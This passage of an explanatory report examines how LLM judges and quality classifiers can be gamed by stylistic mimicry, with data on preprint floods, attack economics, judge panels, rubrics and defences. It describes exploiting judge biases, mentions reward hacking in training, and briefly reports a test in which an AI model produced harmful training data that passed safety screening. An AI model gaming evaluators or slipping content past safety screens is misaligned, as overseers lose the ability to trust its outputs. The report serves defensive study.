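Kusumegi and colleagues used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality for papers posted since 2023. Greater complexity was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM help, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. The same reversal occurred for promotional language.

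Publication by June 2024 is a poor test for a paper posted that spring, although the analysis accounted for the month of posting. A second dataset avoids this problem because it has referees' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024, whether or not they were accepted. Those scores showed the same reversal.

None of this proves that LLMs made any paper worse. The most complex of the assisted abstracts may be the ones that an LLM wrote almost entirely, and authors who hand over the whole abstract may also take less care with their research. The detector would also miss authors who had heavily edited an LLM's text. But the reversal matters for editors and classifiers whatever its cause. A classifier that had learned from older papers to reward complexity would have tended to rank the assisted papers in the wrong order.

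Current LLM judges seem to be swayed little by sophisticated language, since Li and colleagues found that it hardly affected a paper's rating. Promotional language is more worrying, because emphasising the evidence and claiming novelty more assertively did raise ratings in the same experiment. Those edits differ from the promotional words that Kusumegi and colleagues counted, but they are similar enough to suggest that LLM reviewers may reward language that now accompanies weaker work.

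### More papers to judge

Making writing easier also increases the number of texts. After authors' first LLM-assisted paper, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who had not adopted LLMs. Kusumegi and colleagues caution that the timing could be misleading, because someone having a productive year has more chances to write a paper that the detector flags.

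The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, whose output rose by 43% to 89% depending on the server. Many of them probably used LLMs to overcome a language barrier, so treating LLM-assisted prose as proof of empty research would be unfair.

Individual journals have felt the increase. *Organization Science*, a management journal, received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so the comparison may understate the change. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, who studied the problem for the journal, attribute nearly all of the rise to papers with AI-generated writing. They scored each abstract with Pangram, the detector that LessWrong uses, and compared the scores with editors' decisions since ChatGPT's release:

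| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The table makes the gap look slightly too large. About 10% of the papers in the last row had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, compared with 4% in the first row, probably because more of them were recent. Even so, editors clearly preferred the papers with less AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors mostly did this by judging quality, without recognising the writing as AI-generated.

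In a comparison of papers by the same authors, the AI score no longer had a significant effect on decisions. This suggests that heavy AI writing was partly a sign of who had submitted a paper, and not the reason it was rejected.

Gartenberg and colleagues also report a decline in writing quality, by which they mainly mean that reading ease fell. They observed the same shift in style as Kusumegi and colleagues, but they treat complex prose as worse writing, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues treat it as a traditional sign of merit. At *Organization Science*, submissions with easier-to-read abstracts did slightly better with editors, so the link between complexity and success may never have held in every field.

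The largest rise is at arXiv, where volunteer moderators check papers but don't review them in depth. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Most of the growth since 2024 seems to have come in 2026, since the 2025 total that Achim (2026) gives in *The Verification Bottleneck* averages about 23,700 a month.

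On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions still rose again, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At two papers each, that takes at least 21,000 submitters, so a handful of people flooding the server can't explain the total unless they controlled thousands of accounts.

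These totals show that a screen has to process far more text than it did two years ago, but not how many of the papers are mimicry. AI also speeds up real research, and Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the time that volunteers can spare. If the screen's false-pass rate stays the same and most of the extra papers are weak, it will pass more weak papers, and a smaller share of the papers it passes will be good.

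### What an LLM judge would have done with job proposals

Galdin and Silbert scored the proposals on Freelancer.com with an LLM after the fact, so employers never saw the scores. Their data therefore allow a more direct comparison between what an LLM judge would have rewarded and how people reacted to the same texts.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of applications per job | 29 | 63 |
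| Average score out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average score with the site's AI tool | – | 11.9 |
| Increase in the chance of being hired for three extra points | 30–40% | About 10% |

Before ChatGPT, a score of 12 was more than two standard deviations above average, and applicants with the highest scores were hired at almost four times the usual rate. An operator might reasonably have set an automatic pass mark at 12. By 2024, more than half of the proposals written with the site's tool would have passed, but scores no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job.

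Employers started to discount well-tailored proposals soon after ChatGPT came out, and discounted them further once the site introduced its tool. A classifier with a fixed rubric and pass mark would have kept rewarding them. An employer who kept trusting uninformative scores could hardly choose better than one who ignored proposals, and would also turn away able people who wrote their own short proposals.

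This comparison is somewhat too favorable to people, because an operator who notices the problem can change an automated rubric in an afternoon. But the operator may not notice, because rising scores look like good news. The freelance site is also an unusually clear case because it records whether the work was completed. A forum that features posts for their depth has no such record to compare with the scores.

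### Who gains most from the help

Cheap writing doesn't always make a score less informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an interview about a forthcoming paper of that name, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can blur the difference between strong and weak applicants under some conditions and sharpen it under others. It depends on a covariance, a measure of whether two things rise together. If $a$ is a writer's ability, $s$ the score the writer would get alone and $g$ the gain from using AI, then

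$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,\, s + g) = \mathrm{Cov}(a, s) + \mathrm{Cov}(a, g)$$

If able people gain more, perhaps because they give better instructions and catch the LLM's mistakes, the last term is positive and scores follow ability more closely. If less able people gain more, the last term is negative, and it can outweigh the first term so that higher scores go with lower ability.

In hiring, the evidence so far points to the second case. Cui and colleagues found that the freelance site's tool improved cover letters most for people who had written weaker ones before. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that LLMs helped weaker applicants most, but the improved letters did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

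An LLM judge might have been easier to influence than recruiters. If its rubric weighted every part of a letter equally, it would reward a better opening paragraph, even though recruiters skim it. Giving more weight to the parts recruiters use would fix this, but applicants would then have a reason to improve those parts with AI too.

Rewarding polish can also change how honest people spend their time. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models authors who divide their effort between substance and presentation. A review process that slightly rewards presentation may do no harm while polish is hard to produce. As polish becomes easier, the same reward can draw effort away from substance, even if reviewers behave as before.

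Removing presentation from the rubric would not be enough if a judge can't recognise substance. Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment in which AI agents produced 936 studies and founded their own journal. Referees who had only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. With so few drafts, the underlying rates could easily be the same.

### Ten thousand imitations

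The people in these studies mostly wanted one job or one publication, under their own names. A stronger adversary produces large amounts of text, uses the scores to learn what passes, and abandons an account when moderators catch it.

In the forum example, the judge passes 160 good posts and 80 others each month. If people also submit 50 imitations and 60% of them pass, 59% of the passed posts are good. With 10,000 imitations and the same pass rate, 6,000 pass and the share of good posts falls to 2.6%. If the forum features 24 of the passed posts at random, usually no more than one of them will be good. The 2.6% is still higher than the 1.8% share among all submitted posts, but the improvement is too small to matter.

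A better judge would help only if it rejected nearly all of the imitations:

| Share of the 10,000 imitations that pass | Imitations passed | Share of passed posts that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6,000 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 13% |
| 1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 64% |

To keep half of the passed posts good, the judge would have to reject 99.2% of the imitations while still passing 80% of the good posts. None of the experiments on style, depth or sincerity came close to that accuracy.

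Volume is therefore the main difference from the community case. A judge with a 10% false-pass rate is usable when a forum gets 800 weak posts, because only 80 get through, but it is nearly useless when ten thousand imitations arrive and 1,000 get through. An operator who validates the judge on ordinary members' posts will measure the same 10% in both situations.

### When an attack pays

Whether anyone would bother depends on the costs and rewards. Suppose that each attempt costs $c$ and passes with probability $f$, that a pass is worth $V$, and that an account costs $k$ and lasts for $m$ posts before moderators ban it. Posting is profitable if

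$$fV > c + \frac{k}{m}$$

For example, suppose a pass is worth 50 cents, 60% of posts pass, the text for each post costs 1 cent and an account costs $1. Each post then earns 30 cents on average. If accounts last for two posts, each post costs 51 cents and the attack loses money. If they last for ten, each post costs 11 cents, and 10,000 posts make a profit of $1,900. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a forum can make an attack unprofitable by shutting down accounts sooner, without improving its judge.

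Freelancer.com's tool writes a proposal at the click of a button, so an attempt takes almost no effort. Some systems still place other burdens on each attempt. Gartenberg and colleagues point out that a paper submitted to a journal is tied up for as long as the review lasts. A forum that replies at once and lets people post freely imposes almost no burden.

**Feedback.** The models that Lyu and colleagues trained needed a few hundred rewarded responses before exploitation took hold. An adversary who submits 10,000 posts a month would get 300 passes in the first month even at a 3% pass rate. The adversary may not learn as efficiently as a model in training, but $f$ is likely to rise during an attack, so a low pass rate in the first week is weak reassurance. If the classifier is public, an adversary can also study it without submitting anything to the forum.

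arXiv tries to discourage unchecked LLM output by relying on scientists' concern for their reputations. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit a paper with such output, including references to papers that don't exist, risk a year's suspension. This is a serious penalty for someone whose career depends on publishing under their own name, but it means little to someone who only wants a text to appear and can open another account.

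A cap works in a similar way. At two posts per account, 10,000 imitations need 5,000 accounts. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) notes that arXiv's limit applies to the submitter, not to every author, so large collaborations can divide submissions among their members. An adversary could do the same with invented members unless the operator makes new identities hard to obtain, which also makes joining harder for honest newcomers.

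**Gain from one success.** If the forum pays $50 for every post that passes, as in the earlier example, each attempt is worth $30 on average. With two posts per account, the attack stays profitable until an account costs about $60.

Larger rewards seem to attract more imitation even among ordinary professionals. Many business schools reward publication in a fixed list of journals. Gartenberg and colleagues identified schools that had published more in those journals after a ranking based on them began in 2005, and matched each with a school that had a similar earlier record but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions of AI-assisted papers increased more at the responsive schools. Gartenberg and colleagues say this measure of incentives is noisy, but the result is what the inequality predicts when $V$ is larger.

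### How a mark of quality loses its worth

Widespread gaming also changes what a pass is worth. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) models a journal whose experts can read only a share $p$ of submissions. An automatic screen checks the rest, and a paper that passes either check gets the same public stamp. Authors can use the screen too, and can fix whatever it flags at a cost $c$. The fixes work on the screen but not on an expert, so they help only with probability $1 - p$.

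If some authors of flagged papers pay for the fixes and others don't, the two choices must be equally attractive. The expected benefit of a fix then equals its cost. If $F$ is the fee for displaying the stamp, the stamp's value $V$ satisfies

$$(1-p)(V - F) = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = F + \frac{c}{1-p}$$

If there is no fee, a quarter of papers go to experts and fixing a paper costs $30, the stamp is worth $40. If fixing costs $24, the stamp is worth $32. The screen's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. Once fixing is so cheap that everybody does it, every paper sent to the screen will pass and only the experts will reject any, so a forum with an LLM judge and no experts would pass everything.

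Fourie makes the generous assumption that the experts never make mistakes, and also assumes that the screen checks only things an author can fix without improving the paper. When a rubric includes real improvements, such as adding a missing explanation, the same process would produce better texts.

Good contributors may also leave when the mark is worth less. In Bichler and Gopal's model, this can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one. Suppose that half of the good writers in the forum example will stay only while at least half of the passed posts are good. That share falls to 50% at 133 imitations a month. With slightly more, those writers leave, the number of good posts that pass falls from 160 to 80, and the share drops to about 33%.

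Removing the extra imitations would not be enough to bring the writers back. If the number of imitations fell to 50, only 42% of the passed posts would be good, compared with 59% if the writers had never left. No study has measured such a tipping point on a real forum, and members probably differ too much to leave all at once. Still, stopping an attack may not undo its effects, which is a reason to act early.

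### Filters that choose training data

Filters for language models' training data face an unusual kind of imitation, because anyone can publish a web page and the page's author has no account to lose. The FineWeb-Edu filter favors pages that resemble those an LLM scored highly for educational value, which in practice means explanatory prose like that in textbooks and encyclopedias.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the pages' scores. This suggests that the filter's scores depend partly on register, the style suited to a particular setting, and not only on what a page teaches. Nait Saada and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about other filters.

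The improved exam results of models trained on FineWeb-Edu don't contradict this. On a web where few people write textbook prose without having something to explain, a filter that selects for that style also selects for substance. It can still discard a forum thread in which a mechanic explains in slang how to find a fault, or keep a smooth explanation that is wrong. A correct account of photosynthesis and one with two steps reversed would probably have similar embeddings, and therefore similar scores.

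LLMs make the second mistake more likely because they write explanatory prose by default, even when there is nothing to explain. A selective filter then concentrates the imitations. FineWeb-Edu kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. If people added 150 billion tokens of hollow explanations, 1% of the collection, and 60% of those tokens passed, the explanations would make up about 6.5% of the filtered data. Removing near-duplicates would reduce that figure if the pages were repetitive, but not if each covered a different subject.

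An adversary gets much less feedback here than on a forum. Months may pass before a page enters a training set, and most developers don't publish what they kept. If the filter is public, though, anyone can get feedback by running it on their own pages.

The gain from success is also hard to estimate. Ordinary spam on a few thousand pages would probably have little effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens. Text designed to change a model's behaviour is more concerning. In a stress test that Anthropic published in October 2026, an AI model produced harmful training data that passed safety screening.

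### The missing record of real attacks

Anthropic ran that test itself, and the screen was for harmful content, not low quality. There seems to be no public account of an outsider who flooded a working LLM-based quality classifier with text that mimicked a high-quality style and profited from it. The nearest real case is the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview, but the researchers had to persuade human readers, not get past a classifier.

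The absence of publicly reported attacks is weak evidence that they are rare. A successful imitation looks like a good post, so operators may never notice it. Operators who discover an attack have little reason to publicise it, since doing so would embarrass them and might help other attackers.

Such attacks may also be rare because most forums offer too little reward to justify thousands of posts, and someone who wants attention may find it easier to buy votes than to learn what the classifier favors. Attacks are more likely where passing the classifier brings money or a lasting credential and new identities are easy to create. An operator can assess both conditions before switching the classifier on.

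## Do better rubrics and panels of judges stop it?

Better rubrics and panels of judges make stylistic mimicry harder, but they don't stop it. Panels work best when their members make different mistakes, and LLM judges make many of the same ones. In one test, nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones would have. Better rubrics and training can block particular tricks. For one medical exam, training a grader on known gaming answers cut the pass rate of the most successful type from 44% to 4%. But writers can switch to tricks the operator hasn't anticipated, and neither rubrics nor panels give a judge any evidence from outside the text.

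### What averaging removes

Suppose that each judge's score is the true quality of a text plus an error with a variance of 1, and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of $r$. If an operator averages the scores of $k$ judges, the variance of the remaining error is

$$r + \frac{1-r}{k}$$

That is 0.2 for five independent judges ($r = 0$) and 0.68 for five judges with $r = 0.6$. When $r = 0.6$, adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.6.

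Averaging the judges' scores removes only the errors they don't share. If a confident tone adds half a point to every judge's score, it adds half a point to the average, regardless of the panel's size.

The errors that judges don't share are still worth removing. For example, if the operator averages five GPT-5.5 ratings for each submission, the gain from submitting an unchanged paper ten times falls from about 0.7 points to about 0.3. The author then has more reason to work on the style instead of resubmitting.

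### Majorities and vetoes

An operator can instead require every judge to pass a text. If an imitation has a 60% chance of getting past each of five independent judges, its chance of getting past all five is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. But if each judge passes 80% of good texts, only $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of good texts get past all five.

A majority vote passes many more of the good texts, 94%, but it also passes 68% of the imitations, more than a single judge does. Voting strengthens whatever tendency most judges have, so it makes an imitation more likely to pass when each judge is already more likely than not to pass it.

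The table applies these rules to the earlier example of a forum under attack, which receives 200 good posts, 800 other posts and 10,000 imitations. Each judge passes 10% of the other posts.

| Rule | Good posts passed | Other posts passed | Imitations passed | Share of passed posts that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 160 | 80 | 6,000 | 2.6% |
| Majority of five independent judges | 188 | 7 | 6,826 | 2.7% |
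| All five judges, independent | 66 | 0 | 778 | 7.8% |
| All five judges, same weakness | 66 | 0 | 6,000 | 1.1% |

In the last row, the judges all respond to the same cue, so an imitation that gets past one gets past all of them. They still disagree about good posts, so the forum rejects most of those, and it keeps out no more imitations than it would with a single judge.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested such rules on 14 LLM judges, which checked feedback that LLMs had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges called it invalid raised this to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments.

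For more than two-thirds of the invalid comments, at most three of the 14 judges objected. These comments were ordinary mistakes, not attempts to get past a panel.

Jain and colleagues also used human-labelled comments to correct for the judges' leniency. They could then estimate the share of valid comments from each LLM to within 1.2 percentage points. A forum could use this method to estimate how many of its posts are good, but not to identify which ones. The method also assumes that a judge is equally lenient with every writer, which would fail if some writers learned what the judge rates highly.

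### How independent are real judges?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine LLMs from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The LLMs had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that would be equally informative is the reciprocal of the variance formula above:

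$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

If the nine judges' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. These comparisons favour the single judge, because an operator without the correct answers wouldn't know which judge was best. But even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

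Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. The two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a panel with one judge from each family was worth only 1.9 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0 votes, on a task where judges chose the better of two responses and the panel was right 93% of the time. Neither task involved stylistic mimicry, and nobody has measured this correlation for judges of depth or sincerity.

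Asking one judge several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers designed to mislead the judge choosing between them. Errors across repeated runs correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. The best judge in the study, GLM-5.1, was right 90% of the time by itself. An operator with a weak judge should therefore replace it before paying for more votes.

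*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found no panel that reliably beat its best member. In 82 of the 83 cases it identified where another kind of grader was confidently wrong, the median score from three LLMs was wrong in the same way. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that weak and strong judges make the same types of mistake in similar proportions.

### Where judges differ

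*Turning Bias into Bugs*, the earlier experiment with adaptive edits, found that weaknesses differ from one judge to another. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), adding biasing features to texts reversed about 35% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts but only about 10% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

Judges may also prefer text by related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four older families of open models compare one another's answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three. This may be partly because judges favour text they can easily predict. An imitator could exploit this by drafting with a model from the judge's family. A mixed panel would reduce the benefit, because only one member would be related to the writer's model.

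Strictness is a less useful kind of difference, because a strict judge and a lenient one can still respond to the same style. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7% of the items it judged, GPT-5.4 53.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 63.5%. If a text must pass every judge, the strictest one will determine most of the results.

An imitator facing a mixed panel does best by targeting cues that all the judges reward. An edit that gains a point from only one of five judges raises the average by 0.2, while an edit that gains a point from all five raises it by a full point. The panel therefore protects against tricks that work on a single judge, but much less against fluent, confident prose.

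### Agreement about style

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue that judges agree partly because of such shared cues. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each score the answers of 32 language models to 100 writing tasks. They repeated this at 11 levels of randomness, for 105,600 evaluations in all.

The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with correlations of about 0.99, but their scores for individual texts had an average correlation of only 0.72. A forum has to decide about particular posts, so it needs judges that agree on individual texts.

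One of the texts was an investor pitch for a company selling after-school tutoring in China. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident forecasts. None of them noticed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021.

Song and colleagues then had each judge write down background information on the subject, list its possible biases, and create its own rubric before scoring. GPT-5.1 now gave the pitch 3.7 and Claude gave it 6.5, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

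For texts by two of the models, the correlation between judges who wrote their own rubrics was only about 0.24. It rose to 0.62 when the judges had to use the same five criteria, such as "content" and "style", although each judge still decided what the criteria meant. The increase of 0.38 is 62% of the higher correlation, so Song and colleagues attribute 62% of the agreement to the shared structure.

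This doesn't prove that the remaining agreement, or the agreement in ordinary use, is mostly about style. Judges with different rubrics might disagree even if each applied its own rubric perfectly, and the study had no human ratings to show which scores were right. But in the case of the pitch, three judges from three companies clearly approved the same well-presented mistake.

Asking judges to recall relevant facts seems useful when a text makes claims they can check. The tutoring company's imitator would then have to describe a legal business, which would improve the pitch. This wouldn't catch a forum member who invents a breakdown, because the judge has no information about that person's life.

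### Choosing judges for each text

Operators can try to improve a panel by combining its scores more cleverly. Developers tried something similar by combining several reward models. *Rubric Dropout* cites some of this work, including a 2024 paper that concludes in its title that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from biases that judges share. In simplified form, their method treats judge $j$'s score as

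$$\text{score}_j = a_j Q + b_j C + \text{noise}_j$$

where $Q$ is quality, $C$ is a shared influence such as length, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ measure how strongly the judge responds to each. The method estimates these influences from patterns in all the judges' scores, without needing correct answers. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores.

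However, the scores don't show which influence is quality. By default, one version of the method assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. This may be reasonable for ordinary posts, but when many posts are imitations, they might differ most in how well they copy the rewarded style, and the method could then measure style instead of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human-rated texts when the assumption is doubtful.

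Another approach is to choose different judges for each text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a method called "jury-on-demand" in *Who Judges the Judge?*. They compared the scores of ten LLM judges with human scores, then trained a small model for each judge to predict when that judge would agree with people, based on features such as length, difficult words and subject. For each new text, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights them accordingly.

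On one task, judging whether an answer was supported by its sources, the system's scores had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.68 with human scores, compared with 0.58 for the average of all ten judges and 0.63 for the best single judge. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.68 means the system put 84 of every 100 pairs of texts in the same order as people did, and 0.58 means 79.

This is a gain, but the system was less accurate on long and complex answers and only partly transferred to new subjects. The reported results also don't include texts written to game the system. An imitator could adjust the length or vocabulary of a post until the system chose more lenient judges.

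### Asking narrower questions

A rubric can score a text on whether it does particular things instead of on how deep or convincing it is. Walsh and Ivan's scoring system works this way, and padding mostly didn't affect its scores. But an imitator can then write text that claims to do those things, as with the stock phrase about being respectful.

Writers gain less from claiming to have done something if the rubric requires them to do it in the text. For example, it could ask for the calculation itself instead of a statement that the author checked the figures. The burnout forum could ask members to describe something they tried and what happened. This would favour the earlier post about not answering email after six over the one comparing rest to soil. But an LLM could easily invent a remedy and its result, so the criterion would make posts more specific without making them more truthful.

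The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used mostly rewarded answers for including things, but a rubric can also subtract marks for errors. Suppose an answer makes five relevant points and three false claims. It scores 5 if the rubric gives one mark for each relevant point, but −1 if the rubric also subtracts two marks for each false claim.

The writer then has to remove the false claims, which makes the answer better, or switch to claims the judge can't check. *Rubric Dropout* mentions an earlier system that adds penalties for known failures, and notes that somebody has to write the penalties. They also can't cover a failure nobody has noticed yet.

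Detailed instructions with examples can make a judge stricter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models grade an LLM's answers to difficult questions, with the correct answers provided. They measured leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. Detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while switching between models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

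Accuracy averaged 96.5%, and prompt design rarely affected it. The examples therefore mainly replaced wrongly accepted answers with wrongly rejected ones. That may suit an operator facing an attack, but on a friendly forum it would turn away more honest members. The judges were also given the correct answer, which a judge of sincerity never has. An imitator who can guess what the examples look like will copy the good ones and avoid resembling the bad ones.

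**Controlling for length and format.** An operator can estimate how much a feature raises scores when quality stays the same, then subtract that amount:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - b\,(\text{length} - \text{average length})$$

Suppose 100 extra words raise the score of an equally good post by half a point. On a forum where posts average 200 words, the adjustment then subtracts one point from a 400-word post. Estimating $b$ from ordinary posts would be a mistake, because longer posts may be more thorough and the adjustment would penalise that thoroughness. The same method works for headings or bullet points, if the operator can count them.

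Padding matters less with better judges. Yang, Hou and Yang found that a measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Once padding stops working, an imitator can sound more certain or claim more novelty without adding words. Those features are harder to measure, and sometimes the work justifies them.

### When separate criteria become one impression

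A rubric with several criteria should make mimicry harder because a writer has to satisfy all of them. This protection is weak if a judge scores every criterion from one overall impression.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found signs of this in Arena-Hard-Auto, the chatbot benchmark described earlier. Four judges rated answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the ratings correlated above 0.93. By the formula used for judges, five criteria with that correlation carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

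The judges' scores on the criteria also didn't fully explain their overall verdicts, leaving 26% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o mini and up to about 90% for a version of DeepSeek R1. A judge can therefore score each criterion and still reach its overall verdict for other reasons.

Some of the correlation is probably real, since a better answer is often better in several ways. The judges were also older models. Cao and colleagues asked newer judges about 87 attributes in separate queries and found that some attributes mattered much more than others.

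Separate queries seem sensible, but they may not be enough. When Feuer and colleagues asked about the criteria one at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the chatbots stayed much the same. If the scores for all the criteria still rise and fall together, an imitator only needs to improve the general impression. An operator can test for this by damaging one quality at a time, such as by adding a factual error to a well-written post, and checking whether only the relevant score falls.

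### Training on known gaming answers

Developers can also train a grader to reject gaming by showing it examples. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, tested this on a system for medical exams. The system gives each answer the same mark as the most similar answer that people have already graded.

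They generated three kinds of answer that a student who didn't know the diagnosis might try: words taken from the question, a summary of the patient's case, and a list that mixes the right answer with wrong ones. All three should fail under the exam's rules. The table shows the false-pass rates.

| Kind of answer | Before training | After training on all three kinds | After training on only the other two |
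|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Right and wrong answers together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

The training worked very well on the kinds of answer it included, and the system still graded real students' answers accurately. The last column shows what might happen when a student tries a kind that was left out of training. Training on the other two kinds protected well against case summaries and mixed lists, but not at all against answers made of words from the question.

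Adding more models to the trained system and taking a majority vote lowered the three rates only slightly, to 1.5%, 2.9% and 3.5%. GPT-4, without this training, passed 11% of the answers made from the question's words, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the mixed lists, in samples of 100. It did worst on the answers made from the question's words, which the trained system handled best. An operator could therefore send an answer to a person whenever the two disagree.

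A low false-pass rate may still not be enough against an attack. If the forum's judge passed 4.1% of 10,000 imitations, readers would see 410 of them, along with 160 good posts and 80 others. About a quarter of the passed posts would be good, which is far better than 2.6%, but most would still be poor.

The forum would also struggle to collect training examples. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues could label their gaming answers as wrong because the exam had correct answers. To train a judge of sincerity the same way, someone would have to know which confessional posts were invented. If moderators labelled posts as invented because of their tone, the judge would learn to reject that tone, even from people who meant what they wrote.

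### Hiding or rotating the criteria

Knowing the rubric can help a writer a great deal, as it helped the untrained model in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that systems that can see a rubric may match its keywords. An operator can keep the criteria private, but imitators can still learn by seeing which posts pass, and honest members will know less about how to improve.

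*Rubric Dropout* tests a different approach, which is to randomly leave out some of each rubric's criteria at each training step. The researchers used it to train small Qwen3 models to answer medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and it scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison was fair. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge not used in training, then graded the models on new questions using full rubrics.

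The table gives the stronger judge's scores, out of 100, for the largest model. The late scores are averages over training steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | Medicine: best score | Medicine: late score | Science: best score | Science: late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Rotation slowed the decline but did not prevent it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak when all the criteria counted, and 16.4 points when half did. In medicine, leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late score than leaving out none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. The researchers ran each condition only once. The stronger judge is also an LLM, so it could share some of GPT-4o mini's weaknesses.

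Random rotation also works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. Suppose a rubric contains three near-copies of "well organised" and the operator leaves out each criterion independently with a probability of 50%. All three will be absent only 12.5% of the time ($0.5^3$), so a tidy layout will usually still earn credit. If the operator instead keeps or drops the three together, they will all be absent half the time. This method, called Block Dropout, further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

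A forum could score all of each week's posts on a newly drawn selection of criteria. A member who knew only one trick, such as ending every post with a lesson, would then benefit only in some weeks. But an imitator with an LLM would cover every criterion each time. The invented scene in the car park outscored the true account of burnout on every criterion, so it would win whichever ones the forum drew.

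## What do human review and evidence of behaviour add?

Human review adds little protection against stylistic mimicry if reviewers see only the text, because most people can't reliably recognise machine-written or insincere writing. Reviewers are more useful for measuring how often a classifier is wrong and for checking decisions that could hurt someone. Evidence of behaviour, such as an author's history or answers to questions, can reveal what no judge could learn from the text. But people can fake behaviour too, and these checks are hardest on honest people who are new or who value their privacy.

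### How well people recognise machine-written text

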